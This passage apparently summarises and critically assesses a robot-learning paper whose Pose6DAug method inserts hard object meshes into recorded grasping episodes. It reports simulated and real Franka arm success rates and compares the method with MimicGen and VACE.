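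To create a training episode, the program erases the original object from a recorded attempt, fills in the background and draws the hard object in its place. The arm's movements stay the same. Once the gripper closes at time c, the object moves with it:

T_object(t) = T_gripper(t) · T_gripper(c)⁻¹ · T_object(c).

Each T describes a position and orientation. If the gripper has risen 20 cm since it closed, the object has also risen 20 cm. The camera views are consistent because they all show the same mesh in the same place. The program also rotates and shifts the object at random to add variety, and it resizes objects that would be too short for the gripper to grasp.

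The recorded grip must still suit the new object, which restricts the changes allowed. When Lee and colleagues exceeded their usual limits, extra rotation did no harm, but shifts outside a range of about 10 mm made the grasp implausible in 24 of 56 cases. Shrinking the object by 10% to 20% from its fitted size made the grasp implausible in all eight cases tested.

They made 176 episodes and trained the model further on these alone. The table shows how often the model then succeeded with the eight hard objects. VACE is a video-editing model that replaces the object separately in each camera view. MimicGen adapts recorded movements to new objects in the simulator and keeps the successful attempts, which left only 44 episodes.

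| Further training | Successes in 160 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 9.4% |
| MimicGen | 9 | 5.6% |
| VACE | 24 | 15.0% |
| Hard objects, pose and size unchanged | 22 | 13.8% |
| Original objects, pose and size changed | 25 | 15.6% |
| Pose6DAug: hard objects, pose and size changed | 34 | 21.2% |

The full method more than doubled the success rate, but rotating, shifting and resizing the original objects achieved about half of that gain without any hard objects, raising the rate to 15.6%. The full method had 34 successes and the version without hard objects had 25. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the value of inserting hard objects is uncertain.

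In another experiment, Lee and colleagues combined the new episodes with the original training data. The success rate rose from 47.2% to 49.5% over all episodes, and from 36.9% to 42.9% on kinds of object absent from the training data. The 16.5% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, and matches the relative difference between 21.2% for VACE and 24.7% for Pose6DAug on unfamiliar kinds of object, counting only episodes in which the original model had never succeeded.

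They also tested the method on a real Franka robot arm, which had to put objects from a table into a basket. They recorded people operating the arm, then inserted four new objects into the recordings: a spray bottle, a snack box, an aluminium can and a small doll. Each object had 30 trials. The original model succeeded in 10.0% of them, the model trained with VACE in 8.3% and the model trained with Pose6DAug in 25.0%. VACE's result suggests that extra training alone did not cause the improvement.

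This is good evidence that training on inserted meshes can help a real robot. It is weaker evidence that searching for failures helps, because Lee and colleagues don't report finding the four objects through such a search. They describe the objects as unfamiliar versions of ones in the recordings.
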